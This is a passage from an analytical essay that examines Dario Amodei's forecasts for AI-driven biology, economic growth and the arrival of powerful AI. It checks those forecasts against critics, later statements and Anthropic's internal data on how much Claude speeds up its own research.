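where n is the number of patients in each group and d is the drug's average effect divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how much patients differ from one another. A trial of that size has about an 80 percent chance of detecting the effect. If d is 0.1, each group needs 1,600 patients. If d is 0.5, 64 are enough. A drug that is five times as effective needs only one twenty-fifth as many patients.

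Amodei cites the mRNA vaccines for COVID, which regulators approved in nine months, as an example of fast trials. He thinks approval should arguably have taken about two months. If a very effective drug takes about a year from start to finish, developers can make several attempts within a decade while testing many other drugs in parallel. Trials now take nearly 7.5 years on average, according to a policy paper by OpenAI, which also has an interest in promising faster medicine. At that pace, a developer could not complete two full sets of trials in ten years if it had to learn from the first before starting the second.

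A stronger drug does not shorten every part of a trial. To be reasonably sure that a serious side effect affects fewer than one patient in 1,000, researchers need about 3,000 patients without a single case, however well the drug works. COVID was so common that the vaccine trials soon had enough infections to compare, but a trial of a drug that prevents Alzheimer's has to wait years for healthy people to become ill. Amodei hopes that better cell and animal models, or even simulations, will predict more of what happens in people, and his schedule for slow diseases depends on it.

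### The predictions and their arithmetic

The table lists what Amodei expects within five to ten years of powerful AI.

| Area | Prediction | What he concedes |
|---|---|---|
| Infectious disease | Reliable prevention and treatment of nearly all natural infections | Fast-evolving microbes, such as drug-resistant hospital strains, may persist |
| Cancer | Deaths and new cases both fall by 95 percent or more | Some rare, difficult cancers may remain |
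| Genetic disease | Embryo screening prevents most of it, and a successor to CRISPR may cure most existing patients | Diseases that affect a large share of the body's cells may take longest |
| Alzheimer's | A good chance of prevention, perhaps by simple means | Existing damage may be very hard to reverse |
| Diabetes, heart disease, obesity, autoimmune disease | Much better treatment | None specific to these diseases |
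| Control over the body | People choose their weight, appearance and when to have children | Access may be unequal |
| Lifespan | Doubles to about 150 years | Nobody may know by then whether it has |
| Mental illness | Cures for most of it, including depression, schizophrenia, addiction and PTSD | He is not an expert on psychiatric disease, and conditions rooted in the brain's structure may be harder |

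Amodei notes that cancer death rates have fallen by about 2 percent a year for several decades, and concludes that human science was already on track to eliminate most cancer this century. At that pace, the death rate would drop by about 87 percent in 100 years (1 − 0.98^100). That counts as most cancer but is well short of 95 percent, which would take about 148 years. At ten times the usual speed, 148 years become nearly 15, longer than his window of five to ten years. With 50 years of progress, his lower figure, the death rate would drop by 64 percent. Reaching 95 percent within a century would require a yearly fall of about 3 percent.

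The trend is also weak evidence about new cases, because better treatment can reduce deaths without reducing the number of people who fall ill. And if people lived much longer, they would have more years to develop cancer. Amodei may still be right about cancer, but he needs a reason to think that AI will beat the trend. He suggests two: drugs that stop tumors at a very early stage and treatments designed for the genes of each patient's cancer.

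His lifespan forecast relies on a weaker trend. Life expectancy rose from about 40 to about 75 in the 20th century, so he calls another doubling, to 150, "on trend". But life expectancy at birth is an average, and much of the rise came from saving children. If 30 percent of newborns died at age one and everyone else died at 60, life expectancy would be about 42. If only 1 percent died at age one, it would be about 59, even though adults would still die at 60. Saving every child would add little in a country where few children die, so reaching 150 would require slowing aging itself.

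Amodei concedes most of this. He writes that the last century's gains came mostly from preventing early deaths, often in childhood, and that slowing aging will need different methods. In a footnote, he says this is one place where he is willing to trust a long-run trend despite the biological differences, because he thinks human science would probably have found a way to continue it. He also has some biological evidence, since certain drugs lengthen the maximum lifespan of rats by 25 to 50 percent and some turtles live for 200 years, though the turtles' lifespan doesn't establish that a human body can last that long.

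In another footnote he admits that medicine might double the human lifespan within five to ten years without anyone being able to confirm it in that time. A person who takes a successful drug at 75 would have to live another 75 years to prove it worked. Amodei therefore thinks the most important need may be a reliable biomarker of aging, one that researchers cannot improve without slowing aging itself. He adds that there is no guarantee that biology allows people to live as long as they want.

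He applies the same reasoning to mental illness as to the rest of biology. He expects progress from new drugs and genetics, finer tools for measuring and controlling neurons, theories of how the brain computes, and better therapy, perhaps with an AI coach. Research on artificial neural networks might also help, because they are much easier to experiment on than a living brain. He guesses that human scientists would cure or prevent most mental illness within 100 years without AI, so AI could do it in five to ten. He gives no trend to support the 100-year figure, whereas for cancer he had decades of falling death rates.

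### From medicine to poverty and government

Amodei is less sure that the benefits will reach everyone. He writes that he is less confident about inequality and economic growth than about inventing technology. Economies have many human constraints and much intrinsic complexity, two of his limiting factors. For example, officials may be corrupt, and people may refuse a treatment they distrust. He is most hopeful about distributing medicines, because top-down campaigns have worked before, including against smallpox. He thinks perhaps half of the health benefits could reach even the poorest countries within five to ten years.

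Amodei describes a "dream scenario" in which developing economies grow by 20 percent a year, half from better economic decisions and half from the spread of new technology. That is twice the best performance he cites, the growth of about 10 percent a year in several East Asian economies in the late 20th century. He writes that such growth would raise incomes in sub-Saharan Africa from about $2,000 a head to China's current level in five to ten years. At 20 percent a year, $2,000 becomes about $5,000 after five years and $12,400 after ten. China's level was roughly $13,000 in 2024, so the region would nearly reach it in ten years but would still be far below it after five.

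These figures leave out population growth. If the population grew by 2.5 percent a year, income per head would reach only about $9,700 after ten years. Amodei also says that much of the rest of the developing world would overtake current American income, which he puts at $75,000. Ten years of 20 percent growth would multiply income by 6.2, so to pass $75,000 a country would have to start above $12,000 a head. That is about six times the level of sub-Saharan Africa and far more than most poor countries have now.

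Amodei is even less confident about peace and democracy. He sees no strong reason to expect AI to favor them, and he thinks it might help autocrats by improving propaganda and surveillance. Human opponents can use intelligence too, whereas microbes and tumors evolve but do not plan against doctors. If a government and its dissidents both become ten times better at persuasion, neither may gain ground. He therefore relies on a political strategy in which democracies gain a lead in AI and offer to share its benefits with countries that support them. He calls his ideas for improving courts and public services vague and possibly "unrealistically utopian".

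Amodei is less confident about outcomes that depend more on other people's choices, so his biology forecast is the best test of his method. If AI cannot advance biology rapidly, he has even less reason to expect rapid progress in economics or politics.

### Whether models ask new questions

In *The Einstein AI model* (2025), Thomas Wolf, a co-founder of the AI company Hugging Face, predicted that current methods would give the world "a country of yes-men on servers" instead of a compressed century. Wolf agrees with Amodei that one or two breakthroughs a year account for most scientific progress, but disagrees about what it takes to make them. He was a straight-A student who found, as a doctoral researcher, that he could not invent anything not already in a book. He thinks great scientists differ from top students in that they ask questions nobody else has thought of and doubt what they have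 learned.

Wolf uses CRISPR too. He writes that biologists had seen it as a bacterial immune system since the 1980s, which is about two decades too early, and that Jennifer Doudna and Emmanuelle Charpentier then proposed a much broader use for it. Amodei takes the long delay as evidence that biology needs more talent, but Wolf thinks it shows that the talent needed is the ability to see a familiar thing in a new way. He thinks that AI companies neither train nor test their models for this. Their hardest tests consist of difficult questions with known answers. Fortune (2025) reported in June that he drew a comparison with the game of Go, saying that a machine that masters the rules is impressive but that inventing such a game would be harder.

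Asimov Press' *Designing AI for Disruptive Science* similarly argues that a system trained on electromagnetic measurements might have predicted new measurements perfectly and still never have discovered radio. It warns of "hypernormal science", in which researchers get better at predicting within existing theories and worse at asking new kinds of questions.

Wolf's objection is partly about whether powerful AI will arrive at all, because a system that could not ask an original question would not meet Amodei's definition. Wolf can therefore accept that powerful AI would transform biology while denying that today's methods will produce it. High scores on exam-style tests do not refute him, since he expected models to produce elegant mathematical proofs soon.

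Wolf's examples from physics and astronomy are also less relevant to biology. Copernicus and Einstein overturned theories, but most of the discoveries on Amodei's list are tools. Amodei quotes the biologist Sydney Brenner, who thought that progress in science depended on new techniques, new discoveries and new ideas, "probably in that order". Someone trying to build a better tool, such as a sharper microscope, already knows what question to ask. A model that has read most of the biological literature could also be unusually good at noticing that a fact from one field solves a problem in another. Wolf wrote in March 2025 that language models had not yet produced new knowledge by connecting unrelated facts. Later results could disprove that part of his case without showing that a model can overturn a theory.

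Wolf suggests testing models on a recent discovery they have not seen, to see whether they produce the questions that led to it. He admits this is difficult, because companies train their models on nearly everything people have written.

### Whether more research means more progress

Even a model with good ideas has to work within science as it is now. In *Could AI slow science?* (2025), the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor point out that the number of papers published each year grew about 500-fold between 1900 and 2015, while progress, by the available measures, stayed constant or slowed. They cite a survey in which scientists judged Nobel Prize-winning discoveries from recent decades to be about as important as earlier ones, although science had far more money and people by then. They acknowledge that all such measures are flawed. For example, one based on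 citations does not count AlphaFold as disruptive.

Narayanan and Kapoor suspect that the overproduction of papers is part of the cause. Scientists can read only so many, so as the number grows they concentrate on work that is already famous, and new ideas go unnoticed. Universities reward researchers for publishing often, which favors safe projects. AI makes papers easier to write and could make both problems worse. Narayanan and Kapoor compare this to adding lanes to a highway when the delay is at a toll booth.

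They also worry about errors and about prediction without understanding. Conventional machine learning had already led to errors in more than 600 papers across 30 fields. In another study, a model trained on ten million planetary orbits predicted orbits very well but did not learn the law of gravity. Similarly, astronomers' Earth-centered model of the heavens made accurate predictions, and they could always correct it by adding another small circle, so better predictions alone would never have led them to put the sun in the middle.

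A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum objected that the essay describes AI as it was in July 2025, while the leaders of AI companies are talking about a very different future AI. This is a fair objection to part of the essay. Powerful AI could read every paper and check its own code, and by definition it would be better at theory than today's models. But funders and journals would still slow it down, and people would still need to understand a result before they could teach or regulate it.

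Amodei expects many more talented researchers to speed up discovery tenfold. The more serious problem is that the number of researchers has already grown enormously without a comparable rise in breakthroughs. He can answer that universities added ordinary researchers, not geniuses. Even so, a tenfold increase in talent seems unlikely to be enough to speed up discovery tenfold.

MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, try to calculate how much would be enough. They also predict a century of progress in a decade, but for technology as a whole, and they start from the growth of research effort, whereas Amodei starts from the history of particular discoveries. They use an economic model of how effort turns into new ideas. A standard version is

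growth of technology = c × E^λ × A^(−β)

where E is research effort, A is the level of technology already reached and c is a constant. If λ is below 1, extra researchers partly duplicate one another's work. If β is above 0, ideas get harder to find as technology advances. With λ at 0.5, for example, tenfold progress takes a hundred times the effort at the start, and the effort then has to keep growing to maintain the pace. With their own assumptions, MacAskill and Moorhouse find that a century in a decade would require research effort to rise at least 600-fold over the ten years, or nearly double every year.

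They think AI could supply far more than that. Computing power for running models was growing about 2.5-fold a year and the models' efficiency about tenfold, so the number of AI researchers of a given quality could grow 25-fold a year, while human research effort grows about 4 percent. Even in their conservative scenario, AI effort grows fivefold a year once it matches human effort, which makes it about ten million times larger after a decade. They calculate this would be enough for more than 300 years of progress.

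Their allowance for slow experiments is less convincing. They raise the requirement from roughly a 1,000-fold increase in effort to 10,000-fold, which assumes that enough extra thinking can make up for a shortage of experiments. If the elasticity of substitution between the two is well below 1, no amount of thinking can make up for that shortage. They also point out that a century of progress is an average across fields, and could happen without any progress in medicine if fields such as mathematics and computer science moved fast enough. Drug development is one of their examples of a field that would speed up less. So although they and Amodei arrive at the same speed, their estimate gives little support to his claim about biology.

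### Research or broad automation

Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett argue in Epoch AI's *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D* (2025) that AI would add more to the economy by doing ordinary work of every kind than by doing research. They estimate that research and development contributed about 0.4 percentage points a year to American productivity growth between 1988 and 2022, roughly a fifth of the 1.9 percent annual growth in output per hour of work. About half of that growth came from giving workers more equipment and buildings, and much of the rest from better management, learning on the job and the spread of existing knowledge.

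They also expect companies to automate much of the economy before science speeds up dramatically. Of 14 tasks that medical scientists do, they judged that only six, such as writing papers and grant applications, require nothing but abstract reasoning. Only one of the five most important tasks met that test. The other four involved things like handling toxic materials safely or preparing tissue samples. They reason that an AI able to do the whole job could also do most other jobs, so companies would already be using it across the economy.

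Amodei would reply to the second point that powerful AI can instruct people to do the physical work. This works for one laboratory, but a tenfold speedup across biology might need many more technicians or robots than exist. Erdil and Barnett expect AI to help science mainly by automating all the work that supports it, including building whatever experiments require.

Erdil and Barnett's first point is about economic output, which is a poor measure of what Amodei cares about most. A cheap cure for a childhood disease might add little to national income but matter enormously to affected families. They accept that automated research would be valuable, and expect it to add at least a few percentage points a year to growth even if AI did nothing else. They differ from Amodei mainly over the order of events. If they are right, many people will lose their jobs to AI before it produces the cures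 he predicts.

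## January 2025 to May 2026: when powerful AI would arrive and how fast it would spread

Amodei's biology forecast covers the five to ten years after powerful AI arrives, so the dates of the cures it predicts depend on when that happens. In *Machines of Loving Grace* he discussed the arrival date only briefly, writing that powerful AI could come as early as 2026 but might take much longer. Over the next nineteen months, he, Anthropic and his co-founder Clark gave more definite dates, which they described as anything from possible to nearly certain.

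### From "could" to "we expect"

In January 2025, Amodei wrote in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, an essay about a Chinese AI company, that AI smarter than almost all humans at almost all things was "most likely to happen in 2026-2027". This is a much stronger claim than saying it "could" happen then, because it gives the most probable date. In a February statement on the Paris AI summit, he wrote that a country of geniuses might exist by 2026 or 2027, and would exist "almost certainly no later than 2030".

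On March 6, 2025, Anthropic (2025) sent the White House science office recommendations for a national AI plan. In introducing them on its website, the company wrote that "we expect powerful AI systems will emerge in late 2026 or early 2027". It credited this forecast to *Machines of Loving Grace*, but the essay presents such an early arrival only as a possibility. Anthropic also set a slightly lower standard for powerful AI, requiring intellect "matching or exceeding" a Nobel Prize winner's, while Amodei had required it to exceed a winner's.

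In *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*, a February 2026 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, Amodei recalled saying in his essay that powerful AI would come "in 2026, maybe 2027". He called this a hunch and said he wouldn't be surprised to be off by a year or two.

### The Adolescence of Technology

In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei (2026) turned from the benefits of powerful AI to its dangers. He imagined a national security adviser whose government learns that a country of geniuses has appeared, and sorted the adviser's worries into five groups. The AI might have hostile aims of its own. Terrorists might use it to kill on a large scale, or a dictator or a company might use it to seize power. Even a peaceful country of geniuses might cause mass unemployment and concentrate wealth, and rapid change might destabilize societies in unforeseen ways.

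Amodei was more careful about dates than Anthropic had been. He wrote that powerful AI "could be as little as 1–2 years away", but could also be considerably further out. He saw a decent chance of the short schedule and a very strong chance that powerful AI would come within the next few years. Zvi Mowshowitz took the "could" to mean that Amodei had not fully recommitted to the short schedule. Mowshowitz worried that Amodei was less careful elsewhere, and that people would accuse him of a stupid prediction if powerful AI had not arrived by the end of 2027. Mowshowitz put the chance of it arriving by then between 1 and 10 percent.

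In January 2026, Amodei presented his estimate of "1–2 years" as a repetition of his 2024 essay. But the essay had given 2026 as the earliest date, and one year from January 2026 is January 2027, so the earliest date had slipped by up to a year in fifteen months.

He extrapolated from recent progress. Three years earlier, AI had struggled with elementary school arithmetic and could barely write a line of code. By January 2026 it was starting to make progress on unsolved mathematical problems, and some of the best engineers he had met were handing over almost all their coding to it. If this exponential progress continued, he wrote in a passage that Axios quoted, AI would be better than humans at "essentially everything" within a few years at most. He conceded that it might not continue. The extrapolation is also uncertain because researchers measure progress on tasks they know how to score,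 and "essentially everything" includes many tasks they can't score.

He also thought the extrapolation probably underestimated the pace. AI was writing much of Anthropic's code and so, he wrote, was already "substantially accelerating" work on the next models. Each better model would help produce its successor sooner. He thought AI might be only one or two years from building its next generation autonomously, which would mean between January 2027 and January 2028.

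A few weeks later he told Patel that coding models were making the whole process perhaps 15 to 20 percent faster, up from perhaps 5 percent six months earlier. At 20 percent, a model that would have taken twelve months takes ten. He expected the speedup to reach 25 and then 40 percent, but even 40 percent would only cut the twelve months to about eight and a half. He cited Amdahl's law, under which the loop closes only after AI has taken over every step that still needs a person.

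### What Amodei told Patel about the odds

Amodei gave his most complete set of probabilities in the February interview. He was 90 percent confident of a country of geniuses within ten years. He set aside about 5 percent for events such as an invasion of Taiwan that destroys its chip factories, and another 5 percent for tasks whose results are hard to verify. His examples of such tasks were planning a mission to Mars, writing a novel and making a discovery like CRISPR. Later in the interview he raised the ten-year figure to 95 or even 99 percent. He also had a hunch, "more like a 50/50 thing", that it would take one to two years, or maybe one to three.

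Taken at face value, these numbers mean about even odds by February 2029, a 40 percent chance in the seven years after that, and a 10 percent chance of later or never. The median is therefore two or three years away, although he also said he had very high conviction about "a few years". The same month, according to Business Today's *AI Will Surpass Human Intelligence In 'Few Years'* (2026), he told a summit in New Delhi that AI would surpass human intelligence within a few years.

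His remaining doubt matters most for biology. When he predicted a century of progress in a decade, he was counting discoveries like CRISPR, and making such discoveries was among the tasks he was least sure AI would master. He told Patel that skills learned on checkable tasks were already carrying over to other tasks, so he was "almost certain" that a reliable path existed. If those skills carry over only partly, excellent AI programmers might arrive several years before AI biologists of the kind he described.

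### Fast progress, slower spread

Amodei distinguished the exponential growth in models' capability from a second exponential that follows from it, the models' diffusion through the economy. He expected this diffusion to be faster than for any earlier technology but still to take time. He had already used the distinction in a footnote to *The Adolescence of Technology* to explain how AI might surpass everyone within one or two years and yet take one to five years to disrupt half of entry-level office jobs.

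His main evidence was Anthropic's revenue. He said it grew from nothing to $100 million in 2023, to $1 billion in 2024 and to $9 billion or $10 billion in 2025. He expected growth to slow, since no company can grow tenfold a year for long without outgrowing the economy.

Patel suggested that diffusion is "cope", an excuse people make when a model cannot do a job. He argued that an AI should be much easier to take on than a person because it can read all of a company's messages and files in minutes, and its copies can share what they learn. Employers can also run more copies of a model they have already tested, instead of risking a bad hire. Yet companies hire people all the time despite the trouble, and pay them more than $50 trillion a year. Patel thought that if companies do not hire AI instead, the likely reason is that it cannot yet do the work.

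Amodei replied with the example of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. It is easy for a developer to set up, and developers at large companies have as much reason to use it as those at start-ups, but start-ups adopt such tools many months earlier. At a large company, lawyers and security staff have to approve the tool. Someone also has to persuade executives who know little about AI to spend, say, $50 million, and then someone has to plan how 3,000 developers will start using it.

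This is a good reply because the start-up and the large company have access to the same model, so a difference in the model's ability cannot explain the delay. (The model may still be less useful to a large company with old, complicated software.) But the example supports only a delay of many months. It does little to explain why most jobs still had no AI doing them, which Patel's explanation seems to do better. He had tried for years to build AI tools for his own small business, where no legal department could hold him up. A model might do a seven-out-of-ten job on a task such as picking the best clips from a transcript, but he could not teach it to improve as he would teach an employee.

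When Patel complained about people who say that AI is basically at human level already and only diffusion holds it back, Amodei said he did not believe that either. He said everyone in Washington would know if a country of geniuses existed, and added, "We don't have that now." He and Patel differed mainly on whether models need to learn on the job as people do. Amodei thought broad training might be enough when combined with the ability to take in a million tokens (pieces of words) at once, an amount that would take a person days or weeks to read. He also saw a good chance that Anthropic or another company would solve learning on the job within a year or two.

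### The compute example

Patel then asked why, if Anthropic expected a country of geniuses so soon, it did not buy far more compute. Amodei replied that revenue was running at about $10 billion a year at the start of 2026. A data center takes a year or two to build or reserve, so the company had to decide early how much compute it would want at the end of 2027. If revenue kept growing tenfold a year, it would reach $100 billion at the end of 2026 and $1 trillion at the end of 2027. Anthropic could then in theory commit to $1 trillion of compute a year, or $5 trillion over five years.

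The next table shows what would happen if it signed such a contract and growth fell short. The last column includes no costs other than compute.

| Growth in revenue | Annual revenue at the end of 2027 | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|
| Tenfold each year | $1 trillion | None |
| Slightly less than tenfold | $800 billion | $200 billion a year |
| Fivefold each year | $250 billion | $750 billion a year |
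| Tenfold, but one year late | $100 billion | $900 billion a year |

Amodei said that even in the $800 billion case, no hedge on Earth could save the company from bankruptcy.

Amodei applied the same reasoning to the arrival of powerful AI. Suppose a company orders trillions of dollars' worth of compute starting in mid-2027, but the country of geniuses arrives in mid-2028. For a year, the company pays for data centers that run ordinary models and bring in ordinary revenue. It runs out of money before the geniuses arrive, although its forecast was wrong by only a year. The time powerful AI takes to spread through the economy makes the gap between spending and revenue longer. Amodei thought trillions in revenue might follow powerful AI after one or two years, or possibly five, though he doubted it would take that long.

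A company that buys too little compute has to turn customers away, but it survives. Ma (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei explains his spending caution* that Amodei accepted the risk of buying too little and accused unnamed rivals of "YOLOing", or spending recklessly. Anthropic had announced $50 billion for American data centers in November 2025, while Amazon planned to spend $200 billion in 2026 alone.

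Patel was not convinced. He said he would happily buy $5 trillion of compute to run real geniuses, and that if banks and drug companies were slow to hire them, the geniuses could start their own companies or improve AI. This is a strong answer to the part of Amodei's argument that depends on slow customers. It does not help a company that starts paying for compute in mid-2027 if the geniuses arrive in mid-2028, because the company would pay for a year before they could earn anything.

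Amodei's caution fits the odds he gave. He saw about an even chance that powerful AI would not exist by early 2029, so he had good reason not to stake Anthropic on its arriving by mid-2027. "One to two years" was a hunch he took seriously but would not bet the company on.

Patel said all this sounded compatible with the view that AI would take ten years to generate trillions of dollars. Amodei disagreed, saying it was hard to see how there would not be trillions in revenue before 2030. In the slowest case he found plausible, powerful AI would arrive in 2028, when revenue would be in the low hundreds of billions, and revenue would reach the trillions two years later. He said the industry as a whole was already building on that scale. It was adding perhaps 10 to 15 gigawatts of computing capacity in 2026 and roughly tripling the amount each year, which would give about 300 gigawatts in 2029.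 At $10 billion to $15 billion a year per gigawatt, that capacity would cost $3 trillion to $4.5 trillion a year.

### Clark's odds

Clark (2026) forecast a different event. In *Import AI 455*, the May 4, 2026 issue of his newsletter, he gave a chance of at least 60 percent that "no-human-involved AI R&D" would happen by the end of 2028, meaning a system that "could plausibly autonomously build its own successor". He called this a reluctant view because he was not sure society was ready. He put the chance by 2027 at 30 percent, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic co-founder maps out how recursive AI improvement could outpace the humans*.

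If the earlier date means the end of 2027, Clark thought the event about as likely to happen in 2028 as in all the time before it. If it has not happened by the end of 2027, his numbers imply about a 43 percent chance that it will happen in 2028 (30 divided by 70). He left up to 40 percent for later dates or never. Clark gave only 30 percent to roughly the period in which Amodei thought one generation might begin to build the next, but the two do not contradict each other, because Amodei wrote "may" and attached no probability.

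Axios described the event Clark forecast as an AI model fully training its successor, a stricter condition than the one in his newsletter. The newsletter's forecast would come true if a company had a system able to build its successor, even if the company chose not to let it. The word "plausibly" also leaves room for argument about whether the event has happened.

The Decoder reported that Clark worked mainly from trends in public benchmarks, including SWE-Bench, which tests models on real software problems. Outsiders can therefore examine his evidence, which they can't do with Amodei's impressions from inside the company. But SWE-Bench measures whether a program works, and such tests barely measure the research taste that AI research also requires.

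An AI could meet Clark's condition without being powerful AI, since it wouldn't need to be good at biology or writing novels. It could also arrive before powerful AI and help create it. Both of Clark's dates fall within 2027–2030, when Kaplan expects humanity to decide whether to allow such a step.

### The forecasts that have come due

| Forecast | How firmly stated | By December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
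| October 2024: powerful AI as early as 2026 | Possibility | It did not arrive, which "could" allows for |
| January 2025: AI smarter than almost all humans in 2026 or 2027 | Most likely | Half of the period passed without it |
| March 2025: powerful AI in late 2026 or early 2027 | Expectation | It missed the first date, with a few months left |
| March 2025: AI writes 90 percent of code in three to six months | Prediction | Missed for the industry, unproven for Anthropic |
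| January 2026: powerful AI in one to two years | Decent chance | Open until January 2028 |
| February 2026: a software engineer's whole job in one or two years | High confidence | Open until February 2028 |
| February 2026: powerful AI in one to three years | About even odds | Open until February 2029 |
| May 2026: AI able to build its successor | 30 percent by 2027, about 60 percent by the end of 2028 | Open |

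The prediction about code is the only one whose deadline has clearly passed. Amodei made it in March 2025 at the Council on Foreign Relations, an American policy institute, so the deadline fell between June and September of that year. He added that AI might be writing essentially all code within twelve months. In the February 2026 interview, he said he had made the prediction eight or nine months earlier, though it had been eleven, and that it had come true "at least at some places", including Anthropic.

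Anthropic's later figure makes this doubtful. Fortune (2026) reported in June that Claude was writing more than 80 percent of the code merged into Anthropic's codebase. "More than 80 percent" could include 90, but a company that had passed 90 would probably have said so. Amodei may have been counting all the code Claude wrote, and Anthropic only the code its engineers accepted. Either way, he had not limited his original prediction to Anthropic. If a firm that makes a leading coding agent was probably still below 90 percent in mid-2026, the software industry as a whole almost certainly had not reached that level nine months earlier.

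Patel had pointed out that compilers, the programs that translate a programmer's text into machine instructions, already write all the code in one sense, so the share of lines that AI writes is a poor measure of productivity. Amodei agreed, said that people had misunderstood his prediction, and called 90 percent of the code "a very weak criterion". Engineers also test software, set up machines and discuss designs. If writing code takes a third of an engineer's time, an AI that did all of it instantly would make the engineer only 1.5 times as productive. Amodei expected AI to move quickly through further stages, first writing all of the code, then doing 90 percent of an engineer's tasks, then all of today's tasks, and finally reducing demand for engineers by 90 percent.

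### How the models of late 2026 compare with powerful AI

Mathematics was the field in which the best models came closest to Amodei's standard of intelligence, which includes proving unsolved theorems. In October 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts written by an unreleased model in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*. Many came with proofs that a computer can check, and OpenAI warned that the rest might contain errors. But Amodei's standard requires superior ability in most relevant fields, including biology and writing, and success in mathematics is weak evidence of ability in the others.

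Models also had most of a remote worker's interfaces, including a mouse, a keyboard and the internet. To meet Amodei's standard, they must use these better than the most capable humans. In February 2026 he told Patel that models' scores on OSWorld, a test of computer use, had risen from about 15 percent to 65–70 percent in a little over a year. He said unreliability was still holding back the models' deployment.

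AI models were still clearly weak at working alone for days or weeks. Claude Opus 4.6 had a time horizon of twelve hours, and in September 2026 Help Net Security reported that people had to step in during more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that OpenAI's agents completed successfully.

The other three properties are easier to satisfy. A model can control any laboratory equipment that a computer runs. Agents could work together, at least by handing one another hours of work, as they did at Anthropic by mid-2026. Companies already ran many copies of their models, though Amodei noted in January that the computing clusters projected for about 2027 would be large enough to run millions of copies of powerful AI, so on his schedule the hardware was not due by the end of 2026.

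The late-2026 models thus fell short mainly in breadth of intelligence and reliability over long tasks. Running more copies improves reliability only when the results are easy to check, because then one success in a hundred attempts is enough. This may partly explain why mathematics and programming were ahead of other fields.

### Slower forecasters

*Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports the results of an April and May 2026 survey in which the Forecasting Research Institute questioned a panel of experts and a group of "superforecasters", people with strong records of predicting events. The median expert gave an 80 percent chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that artificial general intelligence exists. Assuming this happens, the median date was 2050 for the experts and 2047 for the superforecasters. Together, the experts' two answers imply a roughly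 40 percent chance by 2050, whereas Amodei gave 90 percent by 2036.

Different definitions explain some of the gap. The institute asked about AI that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. Amodei's definition requires greater ability, but only in most relevant fields, so an AI with a few persistent weaknesses might meet his definition but not the institute's. A panel may also take years to agree that AGI exists. These differences seem unlikely to account for more than a decade, and most of the gap is probably a disagreement about the pace of progress. The institute has said that recent benchmark results suggest the median expert substantially underestimates that pace.

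The absence of powerful AI in December 2026 fits both the experts' expectations and the even odds Amodei gave for early 2029. His forecast about software engineering will be a better test. He told Patel that models might do the whole job, including setting the technical direction, within a year or two, and he allowed for few ways the forecast could fail other than wars and similar disasters.

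## June 2026: how much Claude speeds up Anthropic's research

On June 4, 2026, a month after Clark forecast an AI able to build its own successor, he and Marina Favaro published *When AI builds itself*, an essay with figures on how much of the work of building Claude was already being done by Claude. Some of its evidence was public, such as the rise in time horizons and the results on CORE-Bench, which tests whether a model can reproduce a published paper's results using its code and data. Models succeeded about 20 percent of the time in 2024 and had nearly perfect scores fifteen months later. The rest of the evidence came from Anthropic's own records, most of which outsiders had never seen.

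Clark told Axios that the data held "indications" that AI progress would speed up in the coming years. That is an inference, because the internal figures measure steps in the work, such as writing code or running an experiment, and not how much sooner a new model arrives.

### Code

In May 2026, Claude wrote more than 80 percent of the code merged into Anthropic's codebase, up from the low single digits before the company released Claude Code in February 2025. Anthropic's leaders had publicly claimed 90 percent or more. Favaro and Clark explain in a footnote that the leaders included scripts and experimental code, whereas the lower figure covers only merged lines that the company can trace to Claude. The lines it cannot trace include some generated by other programs. Their explanation makes Amodei's 90 percent claim more believable for Anthropic than the lower figure alone suggests, although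 outsiders cannot check either number.

The share of code written by AI is a poor guide to speed, as Amodei had conceded to Patel. That share also depends on what counts as code. *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?*, an analysis by the AI safety organization Redwood Research, gives the example of a command that someone runs once and throws away.

In the second quarter of 2026, the typical engineer also merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024. The essay's opening instead uses 2021 to 2025 as the baseline, and *Anthropic warns AI could soon build itself without human involvement* (Nolan, 2026) describes the baseline as the period before 2025. The choice of baseline matters because output per engineer was flat through 2024 and then began to climb. If engineers merged twice as much in 2025 as in each earlier year, the 2021 to 2025 average would be 1.2 times the 2024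 level, and eight times that average would be 9.6 times the 2024 level. The 2024 baseline is probably the right one, since Favaro and Clark use it where they discuss the quarterly data.

If output per engineer rose eightfold and Claude wrote 80 percent of it, the other 20 percent was still 1.6 times what an engineer merged in 2024. That is odd, because engineers who mostly direct and review Claude are unlikely to write more code by hand than they did before. Either Claude's true share is well above 80 percent or other programs generated much of the rest. If engineers wrote half as much code by hand as in 2024, that code would be only about 6 percent of the total.

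Favaro and Clark concede that the eightfold rise "almost certainly" overstates the gain in productivity, because it measures quantity and not quality. To address the suspicion that employees might write extra lines to raise the count, they say that Anthropic does not reward people for lines of code. They rely mostly on opinion to judge quality. Many employees, though not all, thought Claude's code was worse than human code in late 2025 and about as good by June 2026.

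Anthropic also measured how often Claude finished a job without help. Another copy of Claude read records of employees' Claude Code sessions and counted a session as successful if Claude Code clearly did what the user wanted without needing correction. On the most open-ended tasks, the success rate reached 76 percent in May 2026, up 50 percentage points in six months. One such task began when a routine upgrade crashed tens of thousands of training jobs. An engineer gave Claude access to the computers and very little explanation, and it found the obscure setting responsible in about two hours. That would normally have taken a person two or three days.

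A Claude judge may miss the same mistakes that a Claude worker makes. Employees also choose what to give Claude, and the mix changes as they learn what it does well, so the rise partly depends on their choices. The 76 percent success rate is for single tasks, and long projects would succeed less often. If a project consists of five such tasks and each succeeds independently, Claude will get through all five without correction about a quarter of the time (0.76^5). "Open-ended" here means that the engineer doesn't know the answer, but in the example everyone could tell when the crashes stopped, and research often lacks such a clear ending.

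### What employees believed

In March 2026, Anthropic polled 130 employees from its research teams. The median respondent estimated that they produced about four times as much with Claude Mythos Preview, then the company's newest model, as they would have without any AI, on the kinds of projects they would have worked on anyway. Favaro and Clark expected the true gain to be somewhat lower, citing METR's research on how badly people judge such gains.

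Between February and June 2025, METR ran an experiment that randomly assigned experienced open-source developers to do each task with or without AI. METR (2026) wrote the following February that tasks took 19 percent longer with AI, with a confidence interval from 2 to 39 percent. On average, the developers overestimated the speedup from AI by about 40 percentage points, believing it saved them roughly a fifth of their time.

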